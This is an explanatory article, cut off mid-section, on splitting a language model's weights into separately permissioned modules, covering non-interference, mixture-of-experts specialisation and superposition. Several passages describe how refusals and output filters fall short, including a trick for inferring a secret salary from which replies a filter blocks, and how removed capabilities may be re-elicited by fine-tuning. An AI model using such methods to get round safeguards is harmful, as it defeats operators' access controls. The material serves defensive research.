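# Dividing a neural network's weights into parts with separate access permissions

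## What does it mean to give part of a neural network its own permissions?

A neural network computes its outputs from numbers called parameters, or weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. A large language model has billions of parameters and normally uses the same ones for every request, whoever sends it. When a payroll clerk and a contractor query the same company chatbot, both draw on the same learned material, and only the instructions and filters around the network can differ. Researchers are studying whether a developer can split the parameters into modules, each with its own access rule. A module is a set of parameters that an operator can switch on or off as a unit. The parameters used for every request, regardless of permissions, form the core.

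This work addresses two practical problems. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that wants to train a code-completion model on its own repositories, although each engineer is allowed to open only some of them. If the company trains on everything, engineers may learn about code they have no right to see, but training only on the shared repositories makes the completions worse. The other problem is misuse. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's post on research by the firm AE Studio, gives the example of virology, which helps a researcher make a vaccine and could help someone else design a pathogen. A method can solve one problem and fail at the other, because the first requires controlling who benefits from particular records and the second requires controlling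 a capability, whichever documents it came from.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding layer turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun five words earlier. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size.

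Neither layer overwrites the vectors it receives. Each adds its output to them. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a block computes

h ← h + Attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and the final step of the network converts it into a probability for each possible next token. This helps with permissions because someone can switch off a module, so that it adds nothing to the sum, and the rest of the network still runs. The drawback is that an active module's numbers go into the same sum as everything else, with no label that later layers could use to identify their source.

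Developers often extend a trained transformer with an adapter, a small trainable addition to a frozen model. LoRA, a common low-rank adapter, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes (W + BA)h for an input h. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A mixture of experts (MoE) instead replaces the single MLP in a transformer block with many parallel MLPs, called experts. A small learned layer called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores.

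Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens in the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as an even choice among 20 tokens, and a loss of 2.7 gives about 15. In ordinary training, any document may change any parameter, and so, as Tiwari and colleagues put it, any part of the training data can affect the output.

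### Least privilege

Designers of operating systems faced a version of this problem half a century ago. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) collected design principles for guarding stored information. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). This limits the damage an error can do and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Two related principles also carry over to neural networks. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system denies access unless it is explicitly permitted.

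Privilege separation applies the idea inside a single program. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) used it to restructure OpenSSH, the widely used remote-login software. Previously, the process that handled each connection kept superuser rights throughout, so one exploitable bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine. In their version, an unprivileged child process handles the network traffic and must request the few operations that need special rights from a small privileged monitor, which checks each request. For example, the child can request signatures made with the server's private key, but it never receives the key itself.

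Unix keeps each process out of the memory of unrelated ones, so the child has only a narrow channel to the monitor. A transformer has no such isolation between its modules. They share the residual stream, which is thousands of numbers wide at every token, and ordinary training stores what the model learns in whichever parameters lower the loss. Anyone who wants separation has to build it into the architecture or the training procedure.

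### Running, holding and updating

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, and contrasts permission to read with permission to write. Weights need three kinds of permission. Permission to run a module lets a user's requests pass through it in a forward pass (the computation from input to output). Permission to hold it lets the user have a copy of its weights and inspect them. Permission to update it lets the user, or a training job acting for the user, change those weights.

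| Permission | Who enforces it in a hosted service | Who enforces it in an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Run a module | The operator, whose servers check credentials on each request | Nobody; whoever has the file chooses what runs |
| Hold a module | The operator, who keeps the file and returns only outputs | The developer, once, by deciding what goes into the file |
| Update a module | The operator, who decides which parameters a training job may change | Nobody, on a downloaded copy; the developer controls only the official version |

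In a hosted service, all of this depends on the operator's own software. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, list what an operator has to trust for a run permission to work: the identity and policy services, the routing code, signed records of which weights are loaded, and the separation of caches. Caches must be separate because a server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to save work. If it reused a privileged user's cache for someone else, that person would receive the restricted module's output without the module running again. In their system, no text in a prompt can change the authorization, and the system denies access if credentials are missing or malformed, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

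Releasing a module's weights openly grants every permission at once, because anyone who holds the module can run it and train a copy of it. A licence can forbid either use but can't technically prevent it. Some researchers propose keyed weights and protected hardware, but without these the developer's only real control is to leave the module out of the released file. The strength of that control depends on how easily the holder can train the missing capability back in. Trying to recover a removed or hidden capability, usually by further training, is called elicitation.

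Update permissions matter for protecting secrets as well as for preventing tampering. If a training job on payroll records is allowed to update the core, everyone with permission to run the core is using parameters trained partly on payroll data.

### Non-interference

The same tradition has a precise standard for secrecy called non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one domain does not interfere with another if nothing done in the first can influence the outputs later seen in the second.

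Tiwari and colleagues adapted the definition to machine learning. Divide the training set D into security domains d₁ to dₘ, each a body of data whose records all require the same credentials. A user's access policy a is the list of domains that user may draw on. Write M(D, a, x) for the probability distribution over outputs when a model trained on D answers request x under policy a. The model satisfies non-interference for a if, for every request x and every pair of training sets D and D′ that agree on all the domains in a,

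M(D, a, x) = M(D′, a, x).

Suppose a company has three domains: the staff handbook, the engineering wiki and the payroll records. In training set D, an employee named Rivera earns 84,000. Training set D′ is identical except that Rivera earns 97,000. The company trains one model on each, with the same code and the same random seed. An engineer's policy covers the handbook and the wiki, which are the same in D and D′, so the two models must give the engineer identical distributions. If the token "84" has a probability of 0.031 after the prompt "Rivera earns" under one model and 0.030 under the other, the system has failed, even though neither model is likely to print the figure. The probabilities must also match for unrelated prompts such as "The canteen opens at", and so must the probability that the answer ends at any given point. A payroll clerk's policy includes the payroll records, where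 the training sets differ, so the two models may give the clerk different distributions.

The definition covers every possible D′, including one whose payroll domain is empty. A system that satisfies it therefore gives the engineer exactly what a model trained without any payroll data would give. The definition also rules out some less obvious leaks. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a router trained on all the data can leak even when only permitted experts run, because restricted records helped determine which permitted experts it picks. The definition cannot correct bad labelling. If someone pasted the salary table into the engineering wiki, the engineer's model is allowed to use it.

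Exact equality is a hard standard to meet, and Tiwari and colleagues also define a looser one. It lets the probability of any set of outputs differ between the two models by a factor of at most e^ε, or about ten percent when ε is 0.1. This resembles the form of differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee that one person's record barely affects a result. But differential privacy limits what every user can gain from the protected data, including the payroll clerk. It also normally protects single records, and its ε grows in proportion to the number of records that need protection together. An ε of 8 per record, which Tiwari and colleagues call moderate, becomes 24,000 for a domain of 3,000 records, which provides no protection. Domains of that size were at the small end in their Reddit data.

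### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A developer who reports that a restricted module is "off" might mean any of the following:

- **Non-execution:** the restricted module did not run on this request.
- **Training isolation:** restricted training changed that module and no other parameters.
- **Absence:** the rest of the model lacks the capability.

Non-execution and training isolation describe how the system runs and how it was trained, so an engineer can check them with execution logs and checksums of the weights. Together they come close to non-interference. If the restricted data changed only the module, and neither the module nor anything else derived from that data is used in the request, then the answer depends only on parameters the data never affected. Both properties are needed, because the core can carry traces of the restricted records even when the module doesn't run, and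 a perfectly isolated module can still leak them if it runs for someone without permission.

Absence can fail even when the other two hold. Huang and Singh added private experts to a frozen open-weight model and trained them on tool use. None of those experts ran on denied requests, and the original parameters stayed unchanged. On 100 held-out tasks that required an exact sequence of tool calls, the model scored 61% with the private experts on and 56% with them off, so most of the skill was already in the public model. Huang and Singh do not claim that turning the experts off removes the skill. The third quantity in their scheme is the gain from switching the module on, and they note that no finite benchmark can prove a capability absent.

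How far absence follows from the other two depends on what is being withheld. Rivera's salary is an arbitrary fact, so a model that never trained on it has little to reconstruct it from. Virology, however, overlaps with cell biology and chemistry that nobody wants to remove. A developer can keep every document labelled "virology" out of the core, satisfying non-interference for those documents, and the core can still answer many virology questions. Some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method separates them cleanly, which Anthropic calls the deeper open problem. For misuse, then, the relevant test is whether each configuration of the model matches its capability profile, the set of capabilities it is meant to have, even after an attacker has tried to elicit others.

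### Why refusals fall short, and what separate models would cost

Developers usually restrict a language model by training it to refuse certain requests and by screening its inputs and outputs with classifiers, smaller models that flag dangerous text. Neither method changes the knowledge stored in the weights, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a determined attacker may find a prompt that gets past both. Password-locked models are trained to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password, but they also keep that capability in weights that every request uses.

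These measures fail the test of non-interference even when they work as designed, because the answers that pass the filter still come from parameters that restricted data shaped. Blocking a reply can also reveal the secret. If a filter stops any reply that contains a true salary, the engineer can ask the model to repeat "Rivera earns 83,000", then "Rivera earns 84,000", and so on, and learn the salary from which reply is blocked. Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults applies here too, since a mechanism that lists what to exclude tends to fail by letting something through, and nobody notices in normal use. Filters are still useful because an operator can add one to a finished model without retraining it, and Huang and Singh regard them as still necessary. However, they restrict the model's behaviour without controlling which parameters take part in producing it.

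Training a separate model for each access policy, on exactly the data that policy permits, meets the standard without any new technique, because restricted records cannot influence a model that never trained on them. But the number of models can grow quickly. With m domains there are up to 2^m policies, which is 16 for four domains, 1,024 for ten, and about a quadrillion for the 50 Reddit communities that Tiwari and colleagues used as test domains. A company would need models only for the policies that somebody actually holds, but each new payroll record would still mean retraining every model whose policy includes payroll. Anthropic judges that even two separately filtered versions would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier developer.

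The alternatives that require less training all have drawbacks. Training only on public data is safe, but a public-only GPT-2 did worse on all 50 of those communities than a copy fine-tuned on the community's own posts. Training one model per domain takes only m runs, but a user cleared for several domains has to pick one, and Tiwari and colleagues found that such users get much better output from a combination. Retrieval keeps restricted documents out of the weights. The documents stay in a database under ordinary access control, and the system copies permitted ones into the prompt. This works well for specific questions but is less suited to absorbing a large body of material or a house style, and long prompts add computation to every request.

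Separate models are therefore most useful as a standard for judging a divided network. The divided network succeeds to the extent that each of its configurations behaves like a model trained only on the data permitted for that configuration, while the whole network takes about as much compute to train as a single model.

### How developers tier access in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI already use whole models, vetting programmes and adjustable safeguards to give customers different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos is available to organizations that pass one of two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos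 5.2*, attributes differences between their benchmark scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one test of scientific research tasks, the two scores were 74.6% and 75.3%.

OpenAI began its scheme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By late November it had three levels, described in the help pages for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity suite. Customers without approval get standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue, which individuals can apply for, reduces refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but by itself leaves the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard safeguards. Daybreak Red, for approved organizations, also reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and gives access to specialized models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, though GPT-6 Cyber needs a further, separate approval. Even approved customers have to enable reduced refusals for each request, and some safeguards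 still apply afterwards.

These are all run permissions, and each applies to a whole model. Requests from Fable and Mythos customers go through the same underlying model, which still contains the virology knowledge. The AE Studio method gives each category of dual-use knowledge a removable module. Anthropic has not applied this method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

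## Do trained networks already contain parts that could be separated?

If ordinary training already sorted knowledge into separate parts, a developer could find the virology part of a finished model and switch it off for customers without clearance. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated a trained network as a graph in which neurons are points and weights are links of varying strength. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the graph into groups with few strong links between them, and found that trained networks usually split more cleanly than untrained ones. But a group of closely linked neurons doesn't necessarily do one job. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber instead chose a function and looked for the weights it needed. They froze a trained network and learned a mask, an on-off switch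 for each weight, that kept only those weights. Different functions relied on partly different weights, but the networks often failed to reuse the same weights when the same function came up in a different place. This is a problem for access control, because removing one copy of a function can leave another copy working.

### Neurons that serve one kind of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, searched six open-weight models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, none of them a mixture of experts. They used 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

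To find the neurons behind a task, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They ran both prompts and recorded the activation z (the output) of every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer. Each neuron then received a score:

attribution = (z on the original prompt − z on the alternative prompt) × ∂L/∂z

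Here L measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative, and ∂L/∂z is the rate at which L changes as the neuron's activation increases. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and ∂L/∂z is 0.1. Its score is 0.15, which estimates how much the preference for "are" would weaken if the neuron behaved as though the subject were singular. A neuron that detects plurals without affecting the verb scores close to zero. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with the activation, but it covers every neuron at once, which matters in a model with more than a million of them. Han and colleagues added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1%, about 1,770 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

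Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of the neurons on their combined lists, against 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains. In the much smaller GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. The grouping therefore seems to depend on the model being able to do the tasks, and shared vocabulary alone doesn't explain it.

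The next step was ablation, which means switching off or deleting a component and measuring what changes. Han and colleagues disabled one task's top neurons while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. Language neurons were the most selective. Disabling them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. The evidence was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning heavily influences the overall same-domain average because it supplies 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. If the four domains count equally, the same-domain loss is 19.1 points.

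### How much survives the ablation

Those figures depend on how the neurons are disabled. In their main experiments, Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt, so that a neuron reading "keys" behaved as if it had read "key". This counterfactual ablation keeps activations within their normal range, but it also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a body of text, and zero ablation sets it to zero. They compared all three on the top 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with these losses on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points:

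| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three methods did more damage inside the domain than outside it, so the specialisation is real. The last column matters most for access control, because an operator who withholds a module removes its contribution without putting a misleading one in its place. The six models averaged between 81% and 85% in each domain, so a loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points would leave an unauthorised user with nearly all of the capability.

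Disabling more neurons helps only up to a point. With the top 5% of neurons under counterfactual ablation, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 43 points in the targeted domain but still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. It also lost 16.6 points in the other domains. The highest-ranked neurons for a task are the most specialised, and each further batch includes more neurons that other tasks need.

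The domains are also much broader than anything a permission would normally cover. A company may want to withhold payroll records, but it has no need to withhold formal reasoning as a whole. The shared neurons that make a domain look like a unit also make it hard to divide into narrower permissions. Arithmetic and code comprehension, for example, share many of their important neurons, so an operator could not easily grant one without the other.

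A field such as medicine is closer in breadth to what an access permission would cover. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. They split each model's output into the direct contributions of its attention and MLP components and tested how well each component could pick the right definition of a medical term on its own. The same four components ranked highest in both models, and the full rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Medical training had changed how much the model relied on existing components without giving medicine a separate set of components. Some of the components that helped to recognise medical jargon also worked on jargon from materials science, so withholding them would affect more than medicine.

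### When removing a part makes the model better

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights for selecting which earlier tokens to draw on. Heads look like convenient units because these weights are separate and a developer can disable a head by setting its output to zero. Earlier studies found heads that can be removed with little effect on the model, and small sets of heads that one task depends on. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads whose removal improves performance on a task.

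They silenced each head in turn, picked the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of those ten. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and measured it on another. Accuracy rose without retraining in all twelve pairings of three small models with four tasks. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other gains ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 points.

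Nguyen and colleagues also built a small mathematical model to show how successful training could produce a head like this. Let U, V and W be random inputs that are each +1 or −1. In task A the network receives U and V and should output bV, ignoring U. In task B it receives U and W and should output aU + cW. Suppose the network has learned the correct coefficients for V and W but applies the same coefficient, t, to U in both tasks. Its average squared error is then t² on task A and (a − t)² on task B. Training on both tasks equally leads to t = a/2, with an error of a²/4 on each. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights can concentrate such a conflicting feature in particular heads. If one head carries the whole coefficient, silencing it sets t to zero, which removes the error on task A and raises the error on task B to a². With a = 2, the errors go from 1 on each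 task to 0 on task A and 4 on task B, so the head reduces the total error even though it makes task A worse.

This is a possible explanation, but Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it accounts for the gains in real language models. Even without an explanation, the gains are a reason not to assume that each head holds one capability and adds it to the rest. An operator who withholds some heads to deny a user one capability might strengthen another that the user isn't supposed to have. The operator would need to test each configuration for gains as well as losses.

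### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models look more promising because they are already divided into experts, and the name suggests that each expert specialises in a subject. OLMoE, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints in 2024, became a standard test case. Its developers reported that some experts favoured particular subject areas and others favoured particular words. Later studies disagree about which tendency matters more.

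Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested directly whether each expert has one subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, often with meanings people can describe. They sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters, then took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would be in one cluster. The average was 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. Experts are thus more coherent than chance, but a typical one handles many unrelated topics.

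Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce this result. First, unrelated topics seldom appear together, so they rarely interfere when they share an expert. This is a form of superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. Second, developers penalize uneven use of experts, because otherwise the router tends to send everything to a few of them and the rest learn little. If the training code calculates this load-balancing penalty over a small batch containing only a few documents, the router has to spread the tokens of a single subject across all the experts.

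*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes "standing committees", groups of experts that are active together whatever the domain. Removing such a group to block one subject would harm every subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), however, finds experts that perform narrow tasks, including some in the middle and later layers that are close to being domain experts. One expert in OLMoE, for example, handles patent and legal citations.

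Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile much of this by looking at the neurons inside the experts. They ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the output, taking into account the weight the router gave their expert, for each of nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. In six models, the top 6.25% of neurons for one sample of a domain overlapped by 58–74% with the top neurons for another sample of the same domain, and by 15–24% with those of other groups. Domains therefore have characteristic neurons, but these sit in experts that also serve other domains. Only 28–40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to that group. This slightly understates the separation between domains, because most domains appeared twice, as multiple-choice questions and as free text, and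 a neuron important to both versions did not count as exclusive.

When Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% of neurons for code to zero, scores on two programming benchmarks fell to 0.4% or less in all six models, four of which had scored above 80% on both. Removing 10% of neurons at random never lowered a score by more than 16 points on any task. The loss was far more complete than the one Han and colleagues saw, although it involved removing a much larger share of the neurons. The result doesn't establish a boundary between code and other abilities, because Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on tasks from the domain they had removed, so the damage to everything else is unknown. Programming scores also fall to zero easily, since one mistake can make a program fail. Removing a random quarter of the neurons in one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also reduced its programming scores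 to almost zero.

Medical ability was harder to remove than coding ability. On PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, five of the six models lost between 4.8 and 38 points after Zhou and colleagues removed their medical neurons. The sixth, Qwen1.5-MoE, improved from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the modified one mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are more often correct. The higher score therefore did not reflect better medical knowledge.

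Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE through training and found that the ranking of neurons kept changing even when the ranking of experts looked stable. The correlation between neuron rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints they examined was only 0.34. The rankings barely moved after the first round of fine-tuning on example answers. A developer who wanted to assign permissions to existing neurons would therefore have to map them late, when all the data had already shaped the shared parameters.

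### Why a standard model fails with only some of its experts

An operator might give a biology team only the experts that biology questions use most. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tested this kind of restriction on a standard mixture of experts with 128 experts per layer. Keeping only the 32 most relevant experts for each subject lowered accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions by about 10 percentage points, and keeping 16 lowered it by about 15. The full model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects on which guessing earns 25%, so losses of this size remove most of its advantage over guessing. With eight experts, the model's output for a simple arithmetic problem was a name followed by the number 2005 repeated many times.

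Wang and colleagues explain the failure by grouping tokens according to the experts they use. In the standard model, the groups had labels such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A sentence about enzymes contains all of these, so its tokens use different experts across the layer, and a whole task needs nearly every expert. An operator who keeps only the experts that seem to be about biology also discards some that handle ordinary English. An earlier, more sophisticated selection method reduced the loss when many experts remained but did not prevent the collapse when few did.

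### How EMO forms groups without labels

EMO is a model with the same architecture and training data as that standard model, and Wang and colleagues changed how the router works during training. One alternative is to assign experts to predefined domains, as FlexOlmo does, but that requires someone to label the data and fixes the divisions in advance. EMO relies only on knowing where each document begins and ends, since most documents stay on one subject. For each document, training proceeds as follows:

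1. The router gives every token t a set of probabilities p_t over the experts, as in a standard model.
2. It averages these probabilities over the T tokens in the document: (1/T) Σ p_t.
3. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. The router sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the remaining ones to add up to one.
5. Each token goes to its highest-scoring experts within the pool. One shared expert processes every token of every document, whatever the pool.

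In a layer with six experts and a pool size of three, a document about enzymes might have average router probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20, so its pool would be experts 2, 4 and 6. For the word "the", the router gives expert 1 the highest probability, 0.5, but expert 1 is outside the pool. The word goes instead to expert 2, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after rescaling. The experts in the pool therefore have to learn to handle common words as well as enzymes, which later allows them to work without the others. Documents on related subjects tend to get similar pools because the router already gives the same experts high probabilities for them, and training on those documents strengthens this tendency.

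Two details made this work. Standard load balancing conflicts with the pools because it spreads the tokens of a few documents across all the experts. Wang and colleagues measured expert use across many more documents at once, so that use could even out overall while each document kept to its own pool. They also chose each document's pool size d at random, from the number of experts a token uses up to the full set. A model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts worked well with 32 and worse with other numbers.

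The full EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for each token, and Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens. It scored 42.8% on MMLU, slightly above the standard model, and was between 0.8 and 1.9 points behind on four other sets of tests. The larger difference appears when an operator keeps only the experts most relevant to each subject. Wang and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, in which a standard model trained on a trillion tokens switched to document pools for a final 50 billion. Average MMLU scores were:

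| Experts kept | EMO | Pools only in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

When each model kept a quarter of its experts, EMO lost 1.4 points and the standard model lost about 10. A few example questions were enough to choose the experts. EMO's token groups also had labels such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections" instead of parts of speech. The exception was MMLU's catch-all "other" category, where small subsets of EMO from a shorter training run did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the subsets are specialised.

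EMO also offers a first indication that separate update permissions could work. Wang and colleagues took out a group of 32 experts, fine-tuned it alone and put it back. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the fine-tuned group did by itself. They describe this as a preliminary test.

### Whether the excluded knowledge is gone

Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in an application for children, or make biomedical experts available only under certain conditions. Their experiments keep the experts for a subject and show that these are enough to answer questions about it, but don't test whether the model can still answer without them. Testing that for biomedicine would require removing the biomedical experts, keeping all the others and asking biomedical questions, then checking whether modest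 fine-tuning brings the missing answers back.

The remaining experts probably still hold a lot of biomedical knowledge. EMO's training rewards a pool for being self-sufficient and does not penalize two pools for learning the same fact. The random pool sizes run from 8 to 127, so the average pool contains more than half of the experts that the router can choose from. A typical biomedical document can therefore update many experts outside any small biomedical group. It can also update the shared expert, the attention layers and the embeddings. These belong to the core, so it is clear even without querying the model that EMO fails the test of non-interference.

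Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, even with experts built to be removed. They started from pretrained mixture-of-experts models, in which hazardous and general knowledge were already mixed across the original experts, and trained additional experts to take over the hazardous part. After they removed the new experts, some of the hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in shared parameters that this training had never changed, so they needed a separate unlearning step to reduce it.

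## Why do learned representations cut across permission boundaries?

Ordinary training does not push a network to store restricted knowledge separately. The loss depends only on the probability of the next token, so keeping payroll records and canteen menus in separate weights does not lower it, while sharing weights often does. Sharing happens through superposition, skills that many subjects need, and redundancy.

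### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the text that a network represents, such as "this sentence is about a virus". It usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and not to a single neuron. With two neurons, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network can use more than two if it tolerates some overlap. Superposition relies on this overlap. The smallest useful example stores three features in two neurons:

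- feature one: (1, 0)
- feature two: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature three: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each vector has length 1, and any two are 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product with its vector. If only feature two is active, the readings are 1 for feature two and −1/2 for each of the others. A nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes the false readings. The arrangement works well as long as the features seldom appear together.

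Suppose feature one is restricted, and we delete the first neuron because it is the only one that feature uses. Feature one becomes (0, 0), as intended. But feature two becomes (0, √3/2) and feature three becomes (0, −√3/2). Their squared lengths fall from 1 to 3/4, and they now point in exactly opposite directions. A text with both of these features used to produce (−1, 0), which a later layer could read as half of each. It now produces (0, 0), the same as a text with neither.

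Picking a different neuron or direction doesn't help. The three vectors add up to zero, so any linear operation that sends feature one to zero must send features two and three to opposite vectors.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical construction in which superposition fits 64 small circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. This works because only one circuit is active at a time. Features that rarely appear together can overlap with the least interference. This is a problem for access control because subjects that may need separate permissions, such as payroll and virology, rarely appear in the same document. Interference is also hard to predict from the weights. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) found that the angle between two adapters' weight changes only weakly predicted how well the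 adapters would combine.

### Skills that both sides need

Related subjects share weights because they use the same skills. Someone who repairs a security hole and someone who exploits it both have to read the code. A restricted task might require English, chemistry and the details of one laboratory protocol. If ordinary users are entitled to English and chemistry, an operator can withhold at most the protocol details, wherever the weights are placed.

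This kind of overlap appears even in very simple networks. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) mentions a network that learned to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. After training on only half of the digits, such as 0 to 4, the network produced compressed codes that also supported accurate reconstructions of the other half. A three and an eight share many curves, so a network that can encode one has most of what it needs to encode the other.

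In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories, leaving out selected topics. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of a baseline's training compute that the baseline would need to reach the same loss. On stories about deadlines, a model never trained on that topic had a compute ratio of 0.65, so it matched the loss a model trained on everything had reached about two-thirds of the way through training. Removing weights couldn't have lowered that ratio without damaging something else, because no weights in the model had learned from the excluded stories.

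Some entanglement comes from how a network arranges its knowledge, and training can reduce that part. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same copy of English Wikipedia. To separate biology from everything else, they used a form of gradient routing, in which a label on the data determines which parameters that data may update. They applied it for between 0% and 100% of the training steps, in increments of 20 percentage points, and confirmed that the models' internal representations of biology and other subjects moved apart as the share rose.

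Wybitul and colleagues then tested every model with three unlearning methods, which change a finished model's weights to remove selected knowledge. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, unlearning did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the most separated models as in the ordinary model. With the third, the damage was only 1.3 times as large in the ordinary model, and the error ranges overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were identical, so the difference must come from the models, though routing may have changed other properties besides separation.

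Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in subjects less related to biology. This is partly because the unlearning methods had no examples from these three fields to preserve, but they are also the fields with the most in common with biology.

### Components that stand in for one another

Even if an operator finds a component that performs a restricted function, removing it may not remove the function. Every layer reads the residual stream, so removing one component can change what later layers contribute. Suppose that layer 10 adds 3 points to the score for the correct answer and layer 20 adds 1, for a total of 4. Without layer 10, layer 20 receives a different input and adds 3, so the total falls only to 3. Judged by this ablation, layer 10 appears responsible for a quarter of the original score, although it supplied three-quarters.

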